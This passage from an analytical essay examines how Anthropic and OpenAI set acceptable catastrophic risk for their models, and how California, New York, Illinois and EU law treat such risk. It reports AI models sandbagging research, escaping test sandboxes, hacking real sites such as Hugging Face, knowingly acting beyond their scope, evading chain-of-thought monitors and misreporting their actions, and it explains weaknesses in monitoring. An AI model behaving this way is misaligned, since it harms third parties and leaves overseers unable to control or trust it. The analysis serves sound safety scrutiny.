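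In the company-wide report, Anthropic applies these claims to eight routes from sabotage to disaster and rates the obstacles on each as strong, moderate or weak. On one route, a model deliberately does safety research badly, a little at a time. Anthropic rates the model's lack of inclination to do this as a strong obstacle and its own monitoring as a weak one. If Anthropic has misjudged the model's inclinations, little else blocks this route. Anthropic still thinks such a model would be unlikely to make an experiment take more than four times as long, mainly because employees take part in all the critical work.

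Anthropic describes its expectations from training, its test findings, its safeguards and the limits on the model's abilities as "load-bearing" in its argument for most routes, and warns that a substantial change in any one could raise the risk substantially. A model better at concealment than Anthropic believes would weaken both the tests and the monitoring.

Anthropic also relies on the record of Opus 4.5, a similar model that people had used widely without serious signs of dangerous goals. It acknowledges that this reasoning cannot show that all future models will be safe. Two months later it gave the argument less weight, because the gap in ability between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between previous releases.

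These documents are closer to safety cases than to the risk reports Greenblatt proposed, because Anthropic sets out to argue that Opus 4.6 does not pose a significant risk. The developer still bears the burden of proof, but it also still faces pressure to find reasons for a conclusion that lets it continue.

### Automated research and METR's objection

The February argument on automated research rests almost entirely on Anthropic's belief that Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate all the company's AI research. Anthropic considered this sufficient for a "very low" rating.

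The tests supported this less clearly than before. On one set of research tasks, Anthropic had set 0.6 as the score above which it could no longer rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. On another set, it scored at or near the maximum on most tasks, so the results could not show the limit of its abilities.

Anthropic then relied partly on a survey of 16 technical employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could, with better tools, become a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, "with over 50% probability". None thought so. But an employee who put the chance at 40% would also have answered no, so the unanimous answer does not rule out a substantial chance. The respondents were also judging their own employer's model.

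METR said in a May 2026 review that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The published evidence supports METR's criticism. The conclusion may well have been right, because replacing every researcher at Anthropic is a much higher bar than replacing a junior one. However, Anthropic had little evidence beyond its employees' judgement of how far the model fell below that bar, and it had low confidence in its own estimate that the pace of AI progress was steady.

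By August, Anthropic had a new test built from technical problems that its employees had already solved. According to thezvi, a model had to diagnose the cause of each problem, and Anthropic thought a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Outsiders can at least compare scores across reports, although Anthropic both wrote the test and chose the 85% threshold.

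Anthropic also set a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI had made its internal research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The threshold is meant as an early warning. In the scenario that worries Anthropic most, progress in one year would be equivalent to multiplying the resources behind AI research by between a thousand and ten billion.

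### Weapons and the price of further safeguards

Anthropic ran a controlled experiment to test how much Claude helps people plan to acquire known biological weapons. Participants had two days to write a plan, some with only the internet and others with a version of Claude that had no safeguards. Anthropic reports average scores of 25% without Claude and 63% with Claude Opus 4, or 2.53 times as high, though every plan still contained critical failures.

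Anthropic had set 2.8 times, equivalent to a score of 70%, as the level that called for stronger protection. The result was below that, but its 13-point margin of error extended to 76%. Anthropic could not rule out the need for stronger protection, so it applied the protection. This is a good use of a capability threshold, because the company considered the uncertainty as well as the average. It did not repeat the experiment with the more capable Opus 4.6, which already had the stronger safeguards.

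A score on a written plan is not enough to estimate the probability of mass death. Anthropic says that it does not know how skilled real attackers are, that experts disagree about how much hands-on experience matters, and that it has to test with harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

The report is weaker on novel weapons. Anthropic thinks an attack would need several unlikely events in a row: a well-resourced group would have to break international law by trying to design such a weapon, succeed, and then use it or let it escape. It calls each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely, which could describe very different probabilities. If each of three steps had a one-in-ten chance given the ones before, the probability of the whole sequence would be one in 1,000, but at one in 100 each, it would be one in a million. The difference matters a great deal because Anthropic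 thinks the damage could far exceed that of COVID-19.

Anthropic did not extend its strongest safeguards to everything that might help with a novel weapon. It argued that doing so could obstruct beneficial research in the life sciences, and it doubted that any way of reducing the risk to very low levels would be worth the burden on society. This resembles an ALARP argument, but Anthropic gave no estimate of the research that would be lost or the deaths that might be prevented, so readers cannot check whether the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate.

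### Marginal and absolute risk

Anthropic distinguishes two measures of risk for each danger. *Marginal risk* is what its own systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. *Absolute risk* is the risk across the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices. In February, Anthropic gave each danger the same rating on both measures.

Measuring only marginal risk leaves the same loophole as the definition of catastrophe that Clymer's group used. Suppose five developers offer equally helpful models, and there is a 1% chance each year that somebody uses one of them to start a pandemic. Each developer could truthfully report a marginal risk near zero, because the attacker could use another model instead. Measuring absolute risk as well closes this loophole, and thezvi praises Anthropic for including it.

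However, Anthropic's absolute risk is the risk there would be if every developer were as careful as Anthropic believes itself to be. The real total could be much higher if some competitors have weak safeguards. The measure is useful to a regulator deciding whether Anthropic's practices would be good enough as a common standard, but it does not measure how much danger the public faces.

Neither measure fully covers what Anthropic calls acceleration. By building more capable models, the company may help others build them sooner. Competitors can learn from its methods, train their own models on Claude's answers in breach of its terms, or attract investors because Claude sells well. Anthropic admits that other developers might then create similar dangers without comparable safeguards. It also lists ways acceleration could reduce risk, such as keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian governments,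 and does not claim to know which effect is larger. Under British rules, an operator can leave out risks it does not control, but Anthropic would have helped to create these risks, so it has less excuse for leaving them out.

### The societal cost-benefit test

In February, Anthropic concluded that its development and deployment of AI so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test". It reasoned that this work keeps the company in a position to do things that might benefit the public.

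Anthropic puts these benefits in three groups. First, it directs AI towards especially useful work, for example by giving charities discounts of 70–75% and building tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days. Second, it develops safety practices that other companies can copy. Third, it tells governments and the public what its models can do. Anthropic focuses on benefits that the rest of the industry would not provide without it, which is the right comparison for a decision about one company.

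But it does not put a value on the benefits or compare them with a stated expected harm. If the benefits were worth $100 billion a year, they would justify a yearly chance of extinction of at most one in 800,000, counting only present lives and valuing them at $80 quadrillion in total. Including Bostrom's future lives lowers the limit to one in a trillion. A "very low" risk could exceed only the second limit, or both. Anthropic does not have to accept these valuations, but it has to use some valuation, or some other reason, to say that the test has been passed.

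A stronger argument is that some of the claimed benefits are themselves reductions in catastrophic risk. Suppose Anthropic's models add a 0.01% chance of extinction, but its research and advice reduce the chance that other developers cause it from 1% to 0.9%. The total chance falls by 0.09 percentage points. Since both the harm and the benefit are measured in chances of extinction, the benefit would outweigh the harm however bad extinction is, and nobody would have to settle how many future lives count.

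The same argument could also show that Anthropic increases the total risk. If acceleration raised the risk from other developers by 0.2 percentage points, the total would rise to 1.11% despite the company's good work. The result depends on the size of the two effects on competitors, which Anthropic calls difficult to analyse. Anthropic treats acceleration as a "caveat", but on this reasoning it could determine whether the company raises or lowers the total risk.

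Anthropic says that the section on benefits may become more important if risks rise. Its own risk ratings rose over the following six months, so there is more reason now than in February to compare risks and benefits quantitatively.

### Attempts and successes

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reorganised its argument. A model causes harm only if it attempts something harmful and the attempt succeeds, so the company assessed these two steps separately:

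P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also much better at getting around restrictions. The company sometimes saw it take forbidden shortcuts to finish difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions had concealed what they were doing. Anthropic also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It judged that the errors posed no significant danger at this level of capability, but that the same standard of work would not be good enough for more capable models.

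The two steps are not independent. Suppose one model in 1,000 would attempt serious sabotage and monitoring would miss one attempt in 100. Multiplying these gives a one in 100,000 chance of undetected sabotage. But Anthropic might have overlooked a harmful inclination because the model was good at hiding it, and such a model would also be good at avoiding the monitors. If monitoring missed half of its attempts, the chance would be one in 2,000, fifty times as high. Anthropic uses its tests of concealment as evidence for both steps, so a mistake in those tests would make both estimates too low.

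Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected the update and listed the changes at the front. One correction clarified that testers had attacked only one key component of a monitoring system, so the evidence was narrower than the first version had implied.

### Why misalignment rose to "low"

The August report has the most explicit formula in the series. As thezvi describes it, Anthropic defines risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that its safeguards do not prevent. It considers three kinds of misalignment and divides the risk from each into three factors:

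Risk = P(misalignment) × expected harm if it occurs × share of harm not prevented

A *pervasive* fault affects a model's behaviour in a broad range of situations, and a *context-dependent* one appears only in particular circumstances. Anthropic fills in the formula with words:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability or expected harm | Would safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
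| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |

The formula is correct, but it needs numbers, and a phrase such as "very unlikely" can stand for very different ones. If "somewhat likely" in the second row means 60%, then 40% of the harm is not prevented. If "very unlikely" means one in 100, and one in 100 unprevented cases ends in extinction, the overall chance of extinction is one in 25,000, which amounts to 320,000 expected deaths. If "very unlikely" instead means one in 100,000, the expected deaths fall to 320.

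thezvi doubts the second row for another reason. If a fault has gone undetected even though it affects much of what the model does, the company is unlikely to have guarded against it. He also points to a separate claim in the report, that the risk from misalignment somebody deliberately builds into a model is "low". If one part of the risk is low, the total cannot be very low. He would have called the total "medium".

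Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. These happened during tests of hacking ability, in which models were supposed to attack only simulated targets. By thezvi's count, models had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three of them. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed old records, after similar events at OpenAI.

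The incident that most concerned Anthropic involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic then edited the record to make it clearer that the setting was real and ran the model again. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still carried out offensive actions, so confusion about the setting cannot fully explain its behavior.

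Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. A tester who ran 1,000 similar trials would have had only about a 2% chance of seeing one. The incidents were far from catastrophic, and models told to hack are more likely to do so than models doing office work. Even so, the incidents contradict an assumption behind earlier ratings that Anthropic would soon notice if a model did something seriously wrong.

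Anthropic's monitoring of ordinary internal use also has weaknesses. Anthropic disclosed that the system does not cover all activity, and that a filter meant to remove false alarms also removed many genuine ones in tests. A METR employee looked for further weaknesses and found several. Anthropic already knew of weaknesses worse than any of these, so thezvi did not find the result very comforting.

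### The gap in the biological classifiers

Anthropic's main protection against known biological weapons is a set of *classifiers*, separate programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. In August it disclosed that these classifiers had been missing for eleven months from platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the February assessment had overlooked the risk from these platforms. Anthropic therefore revised its February rating of the risk from known biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

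In its February report, Anthropic expected that people would be able to find a highly effective way around the classifiers on at most one day in every five to ten. It wrote that a period with the classifiers switched off would be worse than that, and that it expected such periods to be rare, but one was already under way on the contractor platforms.

The Next Web adds that Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This fits the company's view that an amateur would need a model's help for weeks or months to make a biological weapon, though it had admitted in February that it could not be confident in that view.

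More importantly, Anthropic admits that it now thinks other, similar problems are more likely to exist without its knowledge. Ord and colleagues recommend this correction. The February argument covered stolen models, trusted customers and users who trick the classifiers, and it may have been sound for each of them. It failed because nobody had listed the contractor platforms as a hazard. Their discovery was enough to raise the risk estimate, even without an attack, because it showed that the company's arguments are more likely to be flawed than it had assumed.

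If one oversight can move a rating from "very low" to "low", the first rating left little room for oversights. thezvi makes a similar point about misalignment and thinks the correction makes "very low" harder to defend anywhere in the August report.

### A model for internal use only

Axios reports that Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than its Mythos models. Keeping a model from the public removes most opportunities for outsiders to misuse it, but does much less to reduce the risk of sabotage by the model. Anthropic expects a substantial share of that risk to come from use inside the company, where models get powerful access earliest and could interfere with the training of their successors.

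For that reason, starting to use a model internally is also a deployment decision. According to thezvi, Anthropic now holds a formal review before using a model internally, and it first used Model 2 in a limited way in areas with better controls. The review is much shorter than the one before a public release and is mostly discussion among senior people. Much of its evidence comes from earlier versions of the model, since the finished version has barely been used.

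Nobody outside Anthropic has to approve its decision to deploy a model. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some oversight of Anthropic, can ask for an external review of a risk report, but it did not ask for one of the August report. Anthropic is the author of the assessment, the risk owner and the main commercial beneficiary. METR and other reviewers can criticise its reasoning but cannot stop a deployment.

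## OpenAI's decisions on its Astra models

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, also decides for itself whether its models are safe enough to deploy. On 3 September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated at its highest level of cyber capability. Less than four weeks later it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behavior in tests. OpenAI gave the public far more evidence about its decision to release GPT-6 Astra than about its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

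### Two frameworks

OpenAI's main rules are in its *Preparedness Framework*, which dates from December 2023. They are meant to prevent *severe harm*, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the number of capability levels to two. A model reaches *High* if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and *Critical* if it could open up unprecedented new ones. A High model must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it, and a Critical model must also have them during development.

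OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* followed in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union. It also covers much smaller disasters, starting at just over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Like the catastrophic column of the military risk matrix, OpenAI's definition of severe harm has no upper limit. Safeguards against extinction therefore only have to meet the same standard as safeguards against a cyberattack that kills 8,000 people.

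In the 2025 revision, OpenAI also set five conditions for tracking a danger: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met all five. It left deliberate underperformance in tests, undermining safeguards and self-copying in a research category because they did not yet meet the conditions. Yet a model might use these abilities to escape human control. A company cannot easily set a threshold for something it cannot test, but Collman and colleagues argued about Anthropic that poor understanding of a danger is no reason to think it small. OpenAI partly addressed this omission in 2026 by including loss of control in the Frontier Governance Framework.

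### Tiers that describe abilities

In the newer framework, OpenAI writes that it estimates "the severity and probability of harm" from cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. (It is still working out how to assess a fourth danger, harmful manipulation.) In practice, it sorts models into three tiers for each danger, and the table summarises the upper two.

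| Danger | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Removes bottlenecks that stop small groups from attacking on a larger scale | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| Weapons | Gives novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering work without human help |
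| Loss of control | Roughly matches a human expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect evasion |

These tiers are capability thresholds that OpenAI uses as a proxy for risk, and they don't specify a number of deaths or a probability of harm. If OpenAI gave one Tier 3 cyber model to 100 vetted testers and another to 100 million customers, both would be in the same tier, but the second would be much more likely to reach somebody who wants to attack a hospital. OpenAI can account for this difference only later, when it judges whether the safeguards are good enough.

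OpenAI's definition of loss of control is also very broad. It includes a model that evades its user's controls, one that does something that would count as theft if a person did it, and one that nobody can shut down. OpenAI describes most of the tiers for this danger as exploratory.

### How OpenAI accepts residual risk

OpenAI first runs automated tests that measure proxies for dangerous abilities, having decided beforehand what score would suggest a model has reached a new tier. Staff then consider further evidence, such as attacks by human experts, and make a "holistic judgment" about whether the model has reached that tier. They also weigh the scale and probability of the harm that could remain after safeguards. If this residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels", which OpenAI does not define, the company does not deploy the model until it has added enough protection.

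OpenAI also promises "appropriate safety margins". Engineers usually express a safety margin as a number. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, for example, calculated that very hot air would lose at least 1.6 times as much energy as fusion could supply. OpenAI's example of a margin is instead to treat a capability threshold as crossed whenever it cannot rule out that a model has crossed it. It also treats the best performance its testers get from a model as a lower bound on what the model can do, because users may find better techniques.

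This puts the burden of proof in the right place for capabilities, but OpenAI gives no matching rule for safeguards. It could place a model in the strictest tier on suspicion alone, then release it after judging the safeguards good enough, even though they are just as uncertain.

When OpenAI accepts a risk, it promises to record its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, it will update its published assessment if it has good reason to think the justification no longer holds, for instance because more training has changed the model's abilities or a serious incident has occurred. Otherwise, OpenAI considers every six months whether the assessments of its most capable models need updating. It can skip an update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, even though customers may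 keep using the old one. At Arnold, by contrast, approval of a high risk lapses after a year whether or not anyone has noticed a change.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. As at Anthropic, both bodies belong to the organisation that built the model.

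### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that more than 1,000 agents were involved. The model responsible was unreleased and separate from Astra, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

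Because OpenAI had not released the model, a safety case written for release would have come too late. The Preparedness Framework would not have helped either, because it required safeguards during development only for Critical models, and OpenAI had not yet classified any model as Critical.

OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, judging by later tests, the safeguards it already had on its released products would have prevented the breach. Anthropic made a comparable mistake when it left its biological classifiers off the platforms its contractors used. A developer can measure a safeguard's reliability accurately and still underestimate the risk if the safeguard is missing from some places where its models run.

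OpenAI reported another warning that month in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A few employees had been using a model trained for long tasks, and it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It noted that a persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted.

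After the breach, OpenAI extended its safeguards to training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The pause covered the latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

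It also tightened the isolation of its research systems and began monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. Previously it had focused its monitoring on the uses it considered riskiest. The monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks, so OpenAI accepted a substantial computing overhead as well as a delay.

OpenAI later replayed the records of the July breach through the new monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the replay is weaker evidence that the system would catch an unfamiliar breach, because OpenAI had expanded the monitoring in response to this one.

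### Releasing GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from early test results and expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. The rule for cases of doubt therefore restricted work on Astra before OpenAI was sure of the model's abilities.

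On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the model, describes the evidence. Given only a goal and standard research tools, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system and turned them into working attacks. Astra needed 41 hours in total for the browser, because its first attack worked only on a version that lacked some of the usual protections.

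Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definition of Critical refers to "many" well-protected systems, so OpenAI could have argued for the lower rating, but it chose the more cautious one.

OpenAI considered two ways that Astra might cause severe harm. A criminal could use it to attack a critical system, or the model could carry out an attack nobody had asked for. To prevent misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests, added further checks on suspicious accounts, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber features. To prevent unauthorised action, it relied on further training and monitors that can stop a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful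 cyber tools* (2026) reports that these safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

OpenAI's estimate of Astra's capability had risen since 7 August, which on its own was a reason for more delay. It still released the model two days after the Critical rating because it believed that the new safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. In the Air Force's terms, nearly all of the safeguards reduce the probability of an attack and leave its severity unchanged.

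### How far the safeguards lowered the risk

Most of the published evidence compares Astra with Sol. On prompts designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol 59%, so Astra complied about a fifth as often. In Irregular's tests, Astra was about 2.5 times as successful at hacking. If both ratios held in real use, a malicious request to Astra would be about half as likely to lead to a successful attack as one to Sol.

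But Astra can attack targets that Sol could not. If each successful attack did ten times as much damage, the expected harm per request would be about five times Sol's, despite Astra's better refusals. OpenAI also uses separate classifiers to block requests, which should reduce the risk further. Even if Astra is safer than Sol overall, its remaining risk could be unacceptable.

The refusal rate also offers less protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If each trick has an 8.5% chance of working and the attempts are independent, someone who tries ten has about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI accounts for this in some of its tests by counting a model as robust only if it withstands every attempt in a series.

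The results on unauthorised action are harder to interpret. OpenAI gave both models very difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 independent tests without an attempt would show only that the rate was below about 1%. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

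The UK AI Security Institute got a very different result. Eastern Eye reports that in its simulations, Astra completed an unauthorised software supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. In some runs, Astra identified an action as outside its permitted scope and took it anyway. The institute tested Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards and cautioned that the model might have behaved differently because it detected the simulation.

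Both sets of results could be accurate. OpenAI had modelled its test on the Hugging Face breach and had trained Astra in light of it, so Astra may have learned to behave well in similar situations but not everywhere. The institute's figures don't show how often OpenAI's monitors would have stopped the attacks, but they do weaken the claim that Astra is less inclined than Sol to exceed its authority, which was part of OpenAI's case for release.

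Safety therefore depends more on the monitors, and OpenAI disclosed a problem with them on release day. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its *chain of thought*, the written reasoning that monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out forbidden tasks unnoticed.

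These findings come close to the Tier 2 definition of loss of control, which requires a model to evade detection "reliably". Testers had asked the model to evade detection, and it did not always succeed at sabotage. But if OpenAI handled doubt here as it did for cyber capability, it would have to treat Astra as Tier 2 unless it could rule out reliable evasion.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing results that weaken its own case. However, neither the announcement of 1 September nor the safety overview gives a probability of severe harm, so readers know that OpenAI considered the risk acceptable but not how large it thought the risk was.

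### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave the reasons to the Wall Street Journal.

In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued with a project without asking permission and used outside tools when doing so was unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it also failed to report accurately what it had done. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

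Part of the difficulty was that OpenAI had made GPT-6.1 Astra less prone to what Jain called laziness, or giving up on difficult tasks. A model that keeps trying is more useful to customers, but it may keep trying when it should have stopped to ask. Jain described this as a trade-off and said that OpenAI sets a particularly high standard for models it releases to users.

OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more likely than its predecessor to take unauthorised action. Jain's reported reasons do not include any new ability to cause more severe harm. Capability thresholds do not measure the likelihood of unauthorised action, so a developer that looked only at them might have released the model with the same safeguards as its predecessor.

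OpenAI deserves credit for giving up a planned product launch over faults that had apparently harmed nobody. But the press reports don't give failure rates or describe the bar that the model "didn't quite meet". If they showed, for example, that the model exceeded its authority in 2% of tests when the limit was 1%, outsiders could ask why OpenAI had chosen 1% and check whether it applied the same limit to the next model.

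OpenAI may still release GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, it cited the model as an example of holding back a release that needs more time to meet the company's safety standards.

### The September pause

On 20 September, a different model exploited a network misconfiguration during training to reach the live internet, although OpenAI had meant to keep the model offline. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run after about two and a half hours, according to Mint.

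The monitoring worked even though the isolation failed, which is a good argument for having both. The response was slower than OpenAI had planned. In August, it had told staff to pause a run if they could not show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. If this alert had that priority, the run continued for about two hours too long.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. It adds that OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This removes much of the delay after someone decides to stop a run, but people still need time to decide.

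### Safety cases for training

On 29 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for reinforcement learning. They do not cover the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* groups the guidelines under three aims.

The first aim is to avoid teaching bad behaviour. OpenAI wants developers to check training tasks for loopholes, both manually and with AI agents, and to penalise models that exploit them. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and stop training if the rate exceeds a set limit. Automated graders should not see a model's reasoning, because otherwise the model might learn to write reasoning that scores well while doing something else.

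The second aim is containment. Developers should repeatedly use versions of the model they are training to attack their own isolated environments, and fix any weaknesses. The third is monitoring, with alerts that reach a person on call and automatically pause a dangerous run. Developers should store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter, so that investigators can rely on them.

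These measures partly address Feakins and colleagues' complaint that developers depend on tests at release. But a list of controls lacks the objective and argument that a safety case needs. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

Suppose a developer required that the chance of a model reaching the internet unnoticed be below one in 10,000 per training run. Over 100 runs a year, the combined chance could still be about 1%. To support the limit by testing alone, the developer would need about 30,000 independent escape attempts without an undetected success. Automated attackers might manage that many, but only if they were as inventive as the model in training.

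By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, and that a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from internal use to public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet be confident of a model's alignment. It relies more on alignment as the model gains access to more systems. A mistake about the model's inclinations during training would therefore matter most after release, when the strictest isolation no longer applies.

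### Unfinished rules and unreleased models

OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company considered the original version out of date for models that can hack autonomously. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, told reporters that OpenAI's requirements for safe development already varied with the level of risk.

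OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised framework by late November. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still described OpenAI's tests under the Preparedness Framework in the middle of that month. OpenAI had meanwhile changed much of its practice through announcements and internal requirements, so outsiders have to piece together the rules for its next model from several documents.

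Some of the people building these models doubt that such rules will be enough. On 26 November Business Standard summarised an Axios report that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were questioning whether their companies could safely release some models. Axios's sources described models far more capable than those on sale, and said that some had shown signs of hiding their reasoning or giving misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors. Some researchers thought the companies might have to restrict access to the models, and others questioned whether to train more capable ones before safety methods improve.

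The report relies on unnamed sources, and it is unclear how many employees share these doubts. The report is consistent with what OpenAI had already published about Astra, whose reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. The doubts concern training as much as release. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI approves a model's continued development, internal use and deployment on the basis that the residual risk is acceptable. If monitors can no longer detect what a model intends, OpenAI would need other evidence that the risk is acceptable before it could justify even continuing to train the model.

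## What the law counts as catastrophic and who must be convinced

OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves how much risk from a model is acceptable. Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require, or will soon require, large developers to explain how they make that decision, and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with them. None of these laws sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. In the three American states, a developer can release a model without convincing any official that it is safe. In the EU, the developer also makes the first decision alone, but a regulator then reads its reasons and can have the model recalled.

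### The legal definitions

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *catastrophic risk* as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

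- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as using one template. The laws' main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

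The EU's AI Act instead regulates *systemic risk*, which it defines without specifying a number of deaths. The risk must be specific to the most advanced general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through products built on the models.

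| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity floor | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same | Same | "Significant impact", with no number |
| Probability standard | "Foreseeable and material" | Same | Same | Developer estimates the probability; no set limit |
| Who sets the acceptable level | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, which must justify it to the regulator |
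| Who reads the assessment | Public (summary); Office of Emergency Services (summary for internal use) | Public (summary); an office of the Department of Financial Services (summary for internal use) | Public (summary); state emergency agency (summary for internal use); outside auditor | European AI Office (full report); public (summary where needed) |
| If the risk is too high | Developer follows its own framework | Same | Same | Developer must not proceed until the risk is acceptable |
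| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU entries combine the AI Act with its voluntary Code of Practice. The Illinois entries come from a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state Senate passed.

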